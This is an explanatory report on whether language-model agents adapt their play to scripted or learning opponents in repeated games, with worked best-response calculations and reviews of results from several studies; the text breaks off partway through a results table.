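# Do language-model agents adapt to their opponents? Learning from observed actions and from reading the opponent's strategy

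## What counts as adapting to an opponent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Researchers have one play a game by giving it the written rules, asking for a move and reading the move from its reply. This report calls such a player an agent and the other player its opponent, even in games where both can gain. People increasingly let agents negotiate and divide budgets for them, and in these tasks the best choice depends on what the other side does. It therefore matters whether an agent changes its play to suit its opponent.

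An agent can learn about an opponent in two ways. It can watch the opponent's moves, which gives it a history (the record of past moves and payoffs). Or it can read the opponent's strategy text, which is the complete rule behind those moves, written in ordinary language or as program code.

A very simple match can allow an agent to learn about its opponent either from observed actions or from reading the opponent's strategy. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) had several openly available models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always played Rock, so Paper would win every round. A few rounds of history are enough to show the pattern, and the strategy text would have been just "always play Rock". The models saw only the history, and they played Rock, Paper and Scissors about equally often. Most of them were early models from Meta's Llama 2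 family. The same researchers also tried a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a newer reasoning model, which almost always found the winning move.

### How the information reaches the model

The model receives both kinds of information as text in its prompt, the input it gets before it replies. A typical prompt, printed in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), gives the payoffs in four sentences and then lists the rounds so far in lines such as "Round 1: You played action B, and Player 1 played action B." After each round, the researchers' software adds a line and sends the whole text again. A strategy text, which states the opponent's rule, goes into the prompt next to the rules of the game.

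Nothing inside the model changes along the way. Its weights, the numbers that training fixed, are the same in round 100 as in round 1, and only the prompt has grown. So when an agent adapts within a match, the same weights are producing different moves because the text in front of them is different. (Chance plays a part too, since most models pick their words partly at random. For this reason researchers repeat each match many times.)

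The layout of the prompt can affect whether an agent appears to adapt. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) showed their agents every player's past payments into a shared pool but not the running total. They acknowledge that an agent that added up the payments wrongly could therefore look like one that ignored its partners.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and best response

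A payoff is the number of points a player gets from an outcome. In the usual form of rock-paper-scissors, a win pays +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. This is a zero-sum game, because whatever one player gains, the other loses. Some experiments use other payoffs. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used 3, 0 and −1, which makes the game no longer strictly zero-sum but doesn't change the theory of good play.

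A strategy is a complete rule that says what a player does in every situation it can meet. The best response to a given strategy is the one that earns the most against it, so the best response to "always Rock" is "always Paper", at +1 a round. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so that no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium is for both players to pick each move at random with probability one third. Against any opponent whatever, this mix wins a third of the time, ties a third and loses a third, for an average of

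$$\tfrac{1}{3}(+1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) = 0.$$

The mix is perfectly safe, but it never comes out ahead on average. The models that faced "always Rock" played roughly this way and missed about 100 points they could have won. To win those points, an agent has to exploit its opponent, which means using a weakness in the opponent's strategy to earn more than safe play would. Exploitation is risky because an agent that plays Paper every round loses every round to an opponent that switches to Scissors.

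The other standard game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players can gain. Each player either cooperates or defects, with these payoffs (the agent's first):

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defection is better whatever the opponent does, since it scores 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Most experiments use the repeated game, in which the same two players meet for many rounds and can see what happened before. A defection can then lead the opponent to stop cooperating, so the best response depends on the opponent's rule, and no strategy is best against every opponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's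 Dilemma* (1997) gives two extreme examples. Always defecting is best against players who never look at the history, while always cooperating is better against players who respond to one defection by defecting for good.

### Five scripted opponents

Researchers write the rule that a scripted opponent follows, so they can calculate the best response and compare the agent's play with it. Studies often use five such rules for the prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat is the most famous, because it won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

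The table gives each rule and the best total an agent could reach over ten rounds if it knew the rule and the length of the game. The last two columns give the totals of two agents that ignore their opponent.

| Scripted strategy | Rule | Best possible total | Agent that always defects | Agent that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | 50 | 50 | 30 |
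| Always defect | Defects in every round | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the agent's last move | 32 | 14 | 30 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects in every later round | 32 | 14 | 30 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperates first, then repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and changes it if it earned 1 or 0 | 32 | 30 | 30 |

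The best total of 32 comes from cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, when the opponent can no longer respond. If the agent always defects against win-stay lose-shift, the opponent alternates between cooperating and defecting. The agent's payoffs then alternate between 5 and 1, averaging 3 per round, the same as mutual cooperation.

### What a good score can hide

The agent that always defects does not adapt to its opponents, yet it never loses a match in this table. It beats tit-for-tat by 14 to 9 and win-stay lose-shift by 30 to 5, and it ties only with the opponent that also always defects. Against "always cooperate" it gets the highest score the game allows, using the same moves as an agent that had worked out the opponent's rule. Across the five opponents it scores 118 points, slightly fewer than the 120 of the agent that always cooperates. The best responses would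 score 156.

Huynh and colleagues found much the same thing in real models. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, all players lose their remaining units with a stated probability. Huynh and colleagues placed one model with five scripted partners and found the best response by checking all 59,049 possible sequences of the model's ten moves. Five production models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20, played 1,000 of these games in total and matched the best response exactly in 186. In all 186, the best response was the fair share of 2 units a round, which is close to what most of the models contributed when they played with copies of themselves. When the best response was to contribute nothing, no model did so in all ten rounds.

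General skill can also produce a high score. In *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), twelve models played a tournament of 50 newly generated card games with betting. The best model and the worst differed by about three chips per game. Each match was a single deal, and the agents had no memory of earlier deals and no information about who they were playing, so very little of that gap can come from learning about a particular opponent. The weaker models lost mostly because they misjudged the basic strength of their cards.

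Predicting an opponent's moves correctly is also different from adapting to them. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) describes play as a series of steps in which the agent uses the history to forecast the opponent's next move, works out the best response, acts and receives a payoff. Any of these steps can fail. In the match against "always Rock", the early models could forecast Rock very accurately but still did not play Paper. A good payoff does not prove that every step succeeded, because an agent can also do well by repeating whichever move has worked recently, without forecasting the opponent's moves.

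Adaptation is a change in an agent's play, caused by information about the opponent, that moves it towards a best response. A good score alone doesn't show adaptation, and sometimes the agent has no reason to change. Against an opponent that picks Rock, Paper and Scissors at random with equal chances, every strategy averages 0, so no change can improve the result. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated the equilibrium for 27 of their card games and had ten models play against it. The five strongest broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal, and no player can do better than break even there on average. An agent could keep playing those deals the same way without making a mistake. A test of adaptation therefore needs several opponents with different weaknesses, so that no single fixed strategy works well against all of them.

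### How to measure adaptation

One check for adaptation is to change only the opponent and see whether the agent's play changes. If the agent plays the same way against opponents that call for different best responses, it is not adapting. A change in play is not enough to show adaptation, however, because the agent may change in the wrong direction. In the pool game, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in what four of the five models paid, so these models were clearly reacting to their partners. But one of them, Qwen3-235B, paid more than usual when its partners paid nothing, even though the target was then out of reach and every unit it paid was wasted.

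To judge the direction, researchers compare the agent's payoff with that of the best response. Riemer and colleagues report regret, the average number of points per round by which the agent falls short. Shadarevian and colleagues use an efficiency scale that runs from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{agent's payoff} - \text{worst response's payoff}}{\text{best response's payoff} - \text{worst response's payoff}}$$

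Against "always Rock", the even mix has a regret of 1 point per round and an efficiency of 0.5. It ignores the opponent completely, so an efficiency of 0.5 does not show partial adaptation. The agent that always defects also ignores its opponent, and it earns 94% of the best total against win-stay lose-shift. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what an agent would earn with no information about its opponent.

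An agent that has only the history of play must spend some rounds finding out what strategy it faces, so it shouldn't be expected to score perfectly. Some strategies look identical until the agent defects. A fairer standard is a simple learning algorithm that starts with the same information. The one Riemer and colleagues used had a regret of 0.083 points per round against opponents that repeated a single move, while the Llama 2 models had between 0.86 and 1.02. Huynh and colleagues instead looked separately at payments made after the pool was certain to reach or miss its target, because those payments can't be justified as a way to learn about one's partners.

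Studies can also measure how quickly an agent adapts. Wang and colleagues plotted win rates over 300 rounds beside that of an oracle, a hypothetical player that knows the scripted opponent's rule from the start, and looked at how soon each player came close to it. A harder test changes the opponent's rule mid-match and counts the rounds until the agent has adjusted. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, did this in the prisoner's dilemma. In their results table, the best model recovers in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4, but they write in their introduction that the models adapted more slowly than people, and only ten people took part. Their measure of recovery is also a problem, because their curves track the cooperation rate as it returns towards its level before the switch. If the opponent has switched to always defecting,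 an agent that returns to cooperation is moving away from the best response. A count of rounds is informative only if it ends when the agent's play suits the new rule.

The last measurement compares an agent's earnings when it can read the opponent's strategy text (the disclosed condition) with its earnings when it can't (the hidden condition). Shadarevian and colleagues had three models write programs that play their card games. In the disclosed condition, they added a step-by-step description of the opponent's program to the rulebook in the agent's prompt. The agents faced the same programs on the same deals in both conditions, so luck with the cards and general skill largely cancel out. Disclosure raised earnings by an average of 0.72 chips per game, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 1.30. On five games where the researchers could calculate the best response, the efficiency of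 GPT-5.4 rose from 0.81 to about 1, while the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 in both conditions.

A gap like GPT-5.4's shows that the agent could use the opponent's rule once it had it, but not how much of the rule it could have worked out from the opponent's moves, especially in matches that last one deal. In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), a model watches a fixed opponent play, writes a program meant to reproduce the opponent's moves, and then uses that program to design a strategy against it. The reconstructed code gave a measurable advantage, especially to weaker models that otherwise failed to find an effective counter. Unlike a gain from disclosure, this gain depends on what the model worked out from the opponent's moves.

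## What actions can reveal and what the full strategy adds

When an agent fails to adapt, either it missed something in the history or the history did not contain what it needed. One way to tell these apart is to calculate what a perfect learner would earn from the same information. Even a perfect learner sometimes earns little, and against some opponents it has to give up some earnings to learn the rule.

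### A perfect learner facing two possible opponents

In an example game, the agent and its opponent each choose A or B every round. The agent earns +1 if the moves match and −1 if they don't. The opponent ignores the history and picks A at random with a fixed probability, either 0.28 or 0.63. The agent knows these two types are equally likely, but not which one it faces.

If the opponent plays A with probability $p$, playing A earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, and playing B earns $1 - 2p$. The best response to the 0.28 type is therefore always B, at +0.44 a round, and the best response to the 0.63 type is always A, at +0.26. An agent that reads the strategy text knows which type it faces, so its average is

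$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.44) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.26) = 0.35.$$

With no information, the chance of an A is the average of the two probabilities, 0.455. The agent does best with B, which earns $1 - 2(0.455) = 0.09$.

Now let the agent see one move before it plays. Suppose the move is A. The 0.63 type produces A more often, so Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) raises the probability of that type from 0.5 to

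$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.63}{0.5 \times 0.63 + 0.5 \times 0.28} \approx 0.69.$$

The chance that the next move is also A is then $0.69 \times 0.63 + 0.31 \times 0.28 \approx 0.52$. The agent should switch to A, but it expects to earn only 0.045. If the first move is B instead, the probability of the 0.63 type falls to 0.34 and the chance of an A next falls to 0.40. The agent stays with B and expects about 0.202. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

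$$0.455 \times 0.045 + 0.545 \times 0.202 \approx 0.13.$$

The same calculation works for longer histories:

| What the agent knows | Best average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the type | 0.09 |
| One observed move | 0.13 |
| Two observed moves | 0.16 |
| Ten observed moves | 0.27 |
| The strategy text | 0.35 |

Disclosing the opponent's strategy adds 0.26 a round at the start and 0.08 after ten moves, so a large early gap between the hidden and disclosed conditions is not evidence of bad reasoning. Disclosure also doesn't guarantee a win every round, because the text gives the opponent's probabilities but not its next random draw. Against the 0.63 type, the best response still loses 37% of the time.

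Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, compared language models with a near-perfect learner of this kind. They gave seven model configurations the record of a rock-paper-scissors match between two scripted players and a list of strategies the players might be using. Some of the strategies drew moves at random with fixed probabilities, and others followed a rule based on the other player's last move. A simple statistical method, which picks the strategy that makes the observed moves most probable, was right every time, even with only 100 rounds. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, identified 58% of the rule-following players from 100 rounds and 40% from 1,000. The larger GPT-5 identified 92% from 100 rounds and 80% from 1,000. The match records contained enough evidence at every length, so the errors came from the models.

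### Differences that only a test can reveal

In the example with two types, the opponent's moves give evidence about its type whatever the agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, an opponent that always cooperates and one that plays grim trigger both cooperate in every round with an agent that always cooperates. Each cooperative move then has probability 1 under both strategies, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged however many rounds they play.

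The best play against the two opponents is nevertheless very different. In a game known to last ten rounds, an agent that has read the strategy text can earn the maximum, which is 50 points against "always cooperate" and 32 against grim trigger. Always defecting, the best play against "always cooperate", earns only 14 against grim trigger.

Without the text, the agent has to decide when to defect for the first time. If it first defects in round $k$ and keeps defecting, it earns $52 - 2k$ points against "always cooperate" and $12 + 2k$ against grim trigger. It should therefore defect from the first round if it thinks "always cooperate" is more likely, and wait until the last round if it thinks grim trigger is. If the two are equally likely, it averages 32 points whatever the value of $k$. Disclosing the strategy raises that average to $(50 + 32)/2 = 41$, and an agent without the text cannot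 gain those nine points by reading the history more skillfully.

The same problem arises in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite for testing how learning agents behave with unfamiliar partners. One partner permanently punishes an agent after its first defection, and another does so only after the second. An agent can't know which partner it has, and defecting to find out would make the stricter one defect from then on. The paper therefore recommends simply cooperating with both.

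Game theorists call situations that arise during play on-path, and those that never arise off-path. In a match of steady cooperation, the response to a defection is off-path. A strategy text covers both kinds of situation, while a history covers only the first, so a mistaken belief about off-path behavior can survive indefinitely. An agent that mistakes an opponent that always cooperates for one playing grim trigger will cooperate until the last round, see nothing that contradicts its belief, and give up 18 points a match. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies stable outcomes in which each player responds well to beliefs that fit everything it has experienced. Nothing corrects the players' beliefs about actions they never take.

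Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, call two opponent strategies observationally equivalent if nothing the agent does could produce different evidence about them. Such strategies have the same best responses, since the agent sees its own payoffs, so confusing them does the agent no harm. "Always cooperate" and grim trigger are not observationally equivalent, because one defection by the agent separates them. To guarantee that a learner ends up with an adequate model, Nguyen and colleagues have to assume that it keeps trying every course of action open to it and that the opponent's strategy stays fixed.

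Their experiments also give an idea of how much evidence it takes to learn a full strategy. Leduc poker, a much simplified form of poker, has 468 situations in which a player may have to act. One method, which starts from a list of 48 candidate strategies, came very close to the best response after about 468 hands, provided that some mixture of the candidates matched the opponent. When no mixture matched, it did no better than assuming that the opponent moved at random, regardless of the number of hands. A second method, which needs no list, closed about 94% of the gap in performance between that assumption and the best response, but only after about 46,800 hands. For comparison, Riemer and colleagues gave their models 100 rounds of a far simpler game.

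Poker adds another obstacle because a player who folds never shows its cards. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand and folds half the time when the agent bets. It may be folding every weak hand, or half the hands of each kind. A bet with a middling hand does badly against the first opponent, which calls only when it is ahead, and better against the second. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) calls such pairs of opponents public twins. If the agent's usual play seldom takes these hands to a showdown, playing more hands the same way only makes its estimate of the overall folding rate more precise.

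To learn which hands the opponent folds, Guo's method has the agent stay in some hands until both players show their cards. The agent knows how often the opponent is dealt each kind of hand and sees how often the opponent continues with it, so it can subtract to find how often the opponent folds it. The agent can lose chips by staying in, so Guo allows only tests whose worst-case loss stays within a set limit. A tighter limit can mean fewer informative hands, and halving the margin of error takes about four times as many informative hands. Against one opponent that folded too often, these tests raised the gain that Guo's method could guarantee from 0.485 to 0.692 with a million hands. An agent that writes programs can build a similar test into its opening moves.

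### Changing opponents and the risk of exploitation

All these results assume that the opponent keeps the same strategy. If it doesn't, old evidence becomes misleading. Suppose the opponent in the two-type example plays as the 0.28 type for 20 rounds and then switches to 0.63. An agent that applies Bayes' rule correctly, but believes that the type can't change, needs about 21 further rounds on average before the new evidence outweighs the old. Until then it keeps playing B and loses an average of 0.26 a round. Discounting old moves helps the agent adapt sooner, but discards useful evidence when the opponent's strategy is stable.

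The opponent may also change because of what the agent does. Xie and colleagues point out that each move in a repeated game affects both the current payoff and what the agent can observe next, and that an opponent can adapt too if it predicts the agent's behavior. This makes it risky to exploit a guessed weakness. A best response is often an extreme strategy, and as *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) notes, other players can exploit it, and so can the same opponent if the agent's model of that opponent is wrong.

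Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measure this danger as exploitability, meaning how much more an adversary that knows the agent's strategy could win than it would win against equilibrium play. In Leduc poker, one method they tested responded immediately and fully to whatever it had inferred so far. Against one opponent, it finished 0.66 chips a hand below the level that equilibrium play guarantees. That opponent was following a fixed script and had set no trap; the method lost because it responded fully before it had inferred the rest of the script. A more cautious method waited for firm proof of a profitable weakness, and it never tried to exploit any of the 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread over many decisions.

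An agent can compromise between exploiting its opponent and protecting itself against a wrong guess. In rock-paper-scissors, against an opponent that seems to always play Rock, the agent can play Paper two-thirds of the time and Rock one-third. It then earns an average of 0.67 a round if the guess is right and loses at most 0.33 a round on average if the guess is wrong. Always playing Paper would earn 1 but risk losing 1, so the mix gives up a third of the gain to remove two-thirds of the risk. The general technique, a restricted Nash response, assumes that the opponent follows the inferred model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays to beat the agent. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes it as equivalent to choosing the best response from among strategies whose worst-case loss stays under a limit. Against one opponent, Li and Huang found that $p = 0.5$ captured 46% of the available gain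 with 6% of the full best response's exploitability.

An agent that plays cautiously against an apparent pattern may therefore be acting sensibly, at least early in a match. But caution doesn't justify still playing the equilibrium mix after the opponent has played Rock for 100 rounds, since even a small, safe shift towards Paper would have raised the agent's expected score.

### A theorem about agents that learn from each other

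When both players learn, each is predicting an opponent that is also revising its play. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that such players can still reach an approximate equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) explains their condition, a "grain of truth", as each player giving some positive probability to the strategies its opponents actually use.

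Later work found limits to this result. John Nachbar proved that players can't in general combine such beliefs with best responses after every possible history. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a second obstacle, found by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. In matching pennies, one player wins by matching and the other by mismatching, so the equilibrium requires both to randomise. Rational players randomise only when two moves have exactly equal value. If the payoffs are changed by small random amounts, the players almost never learn to predict each other.

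Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extends the Kalai–Lehrer result to agents that choose partly at random, as language models do. "Zero-shot" here means without special training for the game. In each round, the agent draws one opponent strategy from its current beliefs and plays the best response to it. The version of the theorem for this procedure makes the following assumptions:

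- The game repeats for ever, the players see all moves, and the game is not one like rock-paper-scissors, which has no equilibrium in fixed moves.
- Each agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule over a finite menu of opponent strategies, and the opponent's true strategy is on the menu.
- Every strategy on the menu gives every move at least some minimum probability in every situation.
- Each wrong strategy on the menu keeps making measurably different predictions from the true one along the path that play actually takes.

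The proof first shows that evidence against each wrong strategy accumulates without limit, so the agent's beliefs settle on the true one. If $q_1, q_2, \dots$ are the probabilities the agent gives to the strategies on its menu, then its random draw costs it at most

$$D = 1 - (q_1^2 + q_2^2 + \cdots)$$

on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, compared with the best response to its beliefs as a whole. $D$ is the chance that two independent draws would differ. It is 0.5 for two equally likely strategies and about 0.02 once one of them has 99%. As $D$ shrinks to zero, each agent comes to play almost a best response to accurate predictions. From some round onwards, play then stays close to what some approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game would produce.

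Kang argues that an opponent that learns still has a fixed strategy to find if its way of learning stays the same, because its changing moves all follow from one rule. This argument does not cover an opponent whose owner replaces its program halfway through the match.

The theorem sets no limit on how many rounds the agents need, and it doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach, so permanent mutual defection would satisfy it. It also covers only on-path play, meaning the situations that arise as the agents play. The theorem needs this restriction, which follows an idea of Thomas Norman's, to avoid Nachbar's result. But because of the restriction, convergence doesn't show that the agents know how each other would respond to an untried move.

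Two of the assumptions also conflict when both agents follow this procedure. An agent that has learned how its opponent plays settles on its best move and almost stops playing the others. But its strategy must be on the other agent's menu, where every strategy always gives every move at least a minimum probability. Both assumptions can hold exactly only if the agent is indifferent between its moves. Kang suggests adding small random errors to the menu, but unless the agents make the same errors, the menu contains only an approximation of the true opponent. A more general version of the theorem avoids the conflict by assuming that agents end up playing near-best responses to their beliefs.

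Real agents fit these conditions poorly. Their matches are short, and there is no guarantee that the opponent is among the candidates they consider. The poker results of Nguyen and colleagues show how badly a method can do when it isn't. It is also doubtful that agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports that beliefs decoded from inside Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss drifted away from the rule as interactions grew longer.

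Kang's experiments support a narrower claim, that a model can reach equilibrium play with help from the prompt or from outside code. Copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played each other for 200 rounds in five games, and Kang scored rounds 161 to 180. When the prompt simply asked for a move, play matched some equilibrium in 60% of these rounds in the prisoner's dilemma and in none in two other games. Asking the model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own raised the score to 100% in all five games. The procedure from the theorem scored between 87.8% and 100%, but the model only picked a label for its opponent from a menu Kang supplied, and ordinary code then simulated the possible replies and chose the move. The results don't show that the model adapts to unfamiliar opponents, because every opponent was a copy of itself.

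### What a strategy text does not guarantee

An agent that reads its opponent's strategy doesn't have to infer the rule, but it still has to apply it correctly. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, even when GPT-5-mini had named the right rule, it predicted a rule-following player's next move correctly only 70% of the time, compared with 97% for DeepSeek's reasoning model. In another test, models continued sequences in which each symbol depended on up to eight earlier ones. They did worse as the dependence grew longer, even when the prompt stated the rules. An agent that gains nothing from seeing the strategy may therefore have failed to apply it, even if the text was accurate.

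Applying the rule may also take more calculation than the agent can do. Against a rule without randomness, the agent has 1,024 possible sequences of moves to compare in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and about $10^{30}$ in a 100-round one. Simple rules allow shortcuts. Kang proves that if an opponent looks only at the last few rounds, some best response needs only those same rounds. But even a game that is quick to describe can require a very large strategy. Nguyen and colleagues used a negotiation game that allows at most three proposals, yet a full strategy for the second player has to cover 59,130 situations. And if the opponent's program also reads the agent's program, and one tries to simulate the other, the simulation may never finish.

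The text may also be false. An opponent that always cooperates has a good reason to claim that it plays grim trigger, since an agent that believes the claim gives it 3 points in most rounds instead of 0. A single move in the history that the text rules out would prove the text wrong. But this lie is about how the opponent responds to defection, so the history of a cooperative match never exposes it. To check the claim in the first round, the agent has to defect, and if the claim is true, the agent ends the match with 14 points instead of 32.

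Even an accurate text describes only the strategy the opponent had when the text was written. If the opponent later changes its strategy, an agent that stops watching its actions will keep playing the best response to the old one. For example, if the text gives A a probability of 0.28, an opponent still following it would play A six times in a row in only about one of every 2,000 six-action runs. Seeing such a run is therefore good reason to stop relying on the text.

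## Cooperation games against scripted partners

An agent that keeps cooperating may have worked out that its opponent rewards cooperation, or it may cooperate with everyone. Both kinds of agent can earn the same score. Researchers can tell them apart by adding scripted partners with whom cooperation is wasted. Huynh and colleagues did this most thoroughly in their pool game, published in October 2026.

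### Best responses in the pool game

In this game, six players with 40 units each pay 0, 2 or 4 units a round into a pool that must reach 120 by the end of ten rounds. If it falls short, they lose their remaining units with probability $p$, the risk. In each scripted game, the five partners were all of the same type. There were four types and five risk levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and each of the five models played ten games in every combination, which gives the 1,000 games. The prompt did not mention that the partners followed scripts.

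An agent that pays $x$ in total keeps $40 - x$ if the pool reaches the target, and $(1-p)(40-x)$ on average if it doesn't. The best response then depends on the partners:

- Partners who always pay 0 put the target out of reach, since the agent can add at most 40. It should pay nothing.
- Partners who always pay 4 reach the target by themselves. The agent should again pay nothing.
- Partners who always pay 2 put in 100, so the agent decides the outcome. Paying 20 leaves it with 20 for certain, and paying nothing leaves it with $40(1-p)$ on average. It should pay nothing if the risk is below 0.5 and 20 if the risk is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the two are equal.
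- Partners who copy the group start with 2 and then pay the allowed amount nearest to the other players' last average. One agent can only move that average to between 1.6 and 2.4, so these partners keep paying 2, and the best response is the same as with partners who always do.

A best responder therefore has to take account of both its partners and the risk.

### How the five models played

The table gives the average total that each model paid over ten rounds.

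| Model | Partners always pay 0 | Partners always pay 2, risk below 0.5 | Partners always pay 2, risk above 0.5 | Partners always pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 31.4 | 29.4 | 32.9 |
| Best response | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

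The two middle columns are almost identical, although the best response rises from 0 to 20 between them. The clearest case is Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which paid exactly 2 in every round of all 100 games with partners who paid 2 or copied the group. This was a best response in 60 of those games and a mistake in the other 40.

The outer columns show that most models reacted to their partners. GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to a best response. It opened with 2, as it had to before it knew anything about its partners, and with generous partners it paid only about 2.5 more in the whole game. Luna did adapt, so the title *Cooperation Without Adaptation* is too strong for this case.

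Early payments when partners pay nothing are harder to judge, because the agent may be trying to learn how they behave or encourage them to contribute. But after round 6 (round 7 in a few games), the pool could no longer reach the target even if all six players paid the maximum. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna then almost completely stopped paying. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 went on to pay another 12.1 and 11.1 units per game, which could be justified only if they had added up the pool incorrectly.

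Grok 4.20 hardly reacted to its partners. It opened with 2 or 4 about equally often and then mostly repeated itself. This opening move, made before it had any information, explained 74% of the variation in its total payments, and the type of partner explained 2%. Qwen3-235B had a different fixed habit. With partners who always paid 2, it usually paid 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, and so missed the target by a single payment in 47 of 50 games. At a risk of 0.9, saving those 2 units cut its expected payoff from 20 to 2.2.

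These results cover one game and five models, of which Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 ran without a reasoning mode. They don't show that the strongest current models would play the same way.

### Reacting to a change of strategy

A tournament that Singh and colleagues published in September 2025 seems to show the opposite. They had unnamed language models play the prisoner's dilemma against 240 classical strategies, in matches that either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They conclude that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies and adapted quickly when an opponent changed its rule mid-match.

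The first conclusion is weak evidence about adaptation because it is based partly on the number of wins, and an agent that always defects never loses a match.

On the speed of adaptation, the paper's introduction contradicts its results table, in which the best model recovers sooner than people. The introduction mentions 24.5 rounds, a figure that the results section doesn't explain. The table is the better evidence, since it reports measurements, but it has problems too. The discussion next to it credits people with more cooperation after the switch, while the table has people at 62.3% and the model at 66.8%. The payoffs also can't be points per round. Under the stated rules, a player that cooperates in 81.4% of rounds averages at most

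$$0.814 \times 3 + 0.186 \times 5 \approx 3.37,$$

yet the table gives such a player 4.25.

At best, one unnamed model recovered about two rounds sooner than ten people did. The measure counts a return to cooperation as recovery, even when defecting would give a higher payoff. When an opponent switched from cooperating to always defecting, the models' cooperation fell by only about 20% and then rose again.

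### Asking for a reply to every outcome

A match shows how an agent responds only to the situations that come up in it. To avoid this limit, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, used single prompts instead of matches in their main experiment. They gave each model the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, with the moves called L and R, told it what both players had done in the previous round, and asked for its next move. They repeated this 50 times for each possible outcome of the previous round. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated.

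| Model | Both had cooperated | Only the opponent had defected | Only the agent had defected | Both had defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

The first two columns differ only in the opponent's last move, so all four rules depend on the opponent. GPT-5, the fifth model, also always defected after an opponent defected against it. The last two columns also differ only in the opponent's move, but here it did not affect two of the models' choices. After defecting, Claude Sonnet 4 always went back to cooperating and GPT-4o never did.

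Pal and colleagues then showed the models the last two rounds instead of one. If both players had cooperated in the latest round, four models cooperated regardless of what had happened in the round before. Only Claude Sonnet 4 defected if the opponent had defected against it in that earlier round.

This method gives a complete rule, which the researchers can test against any opponent by calculation. But a prompt with one or two rounds contains very little evidence about the opponent's strategy, so the method can show how a model reacts to a move but tells us little about whether the model would work out an opponent's rule over a long match.

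### Forgiveness and exploitation in other models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. They included prisoner's dilemmas against 13 scripted strategies. Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated just after its opponent had cooperated or defected, across all the cooperation games and opponents. Some of the results were:

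| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

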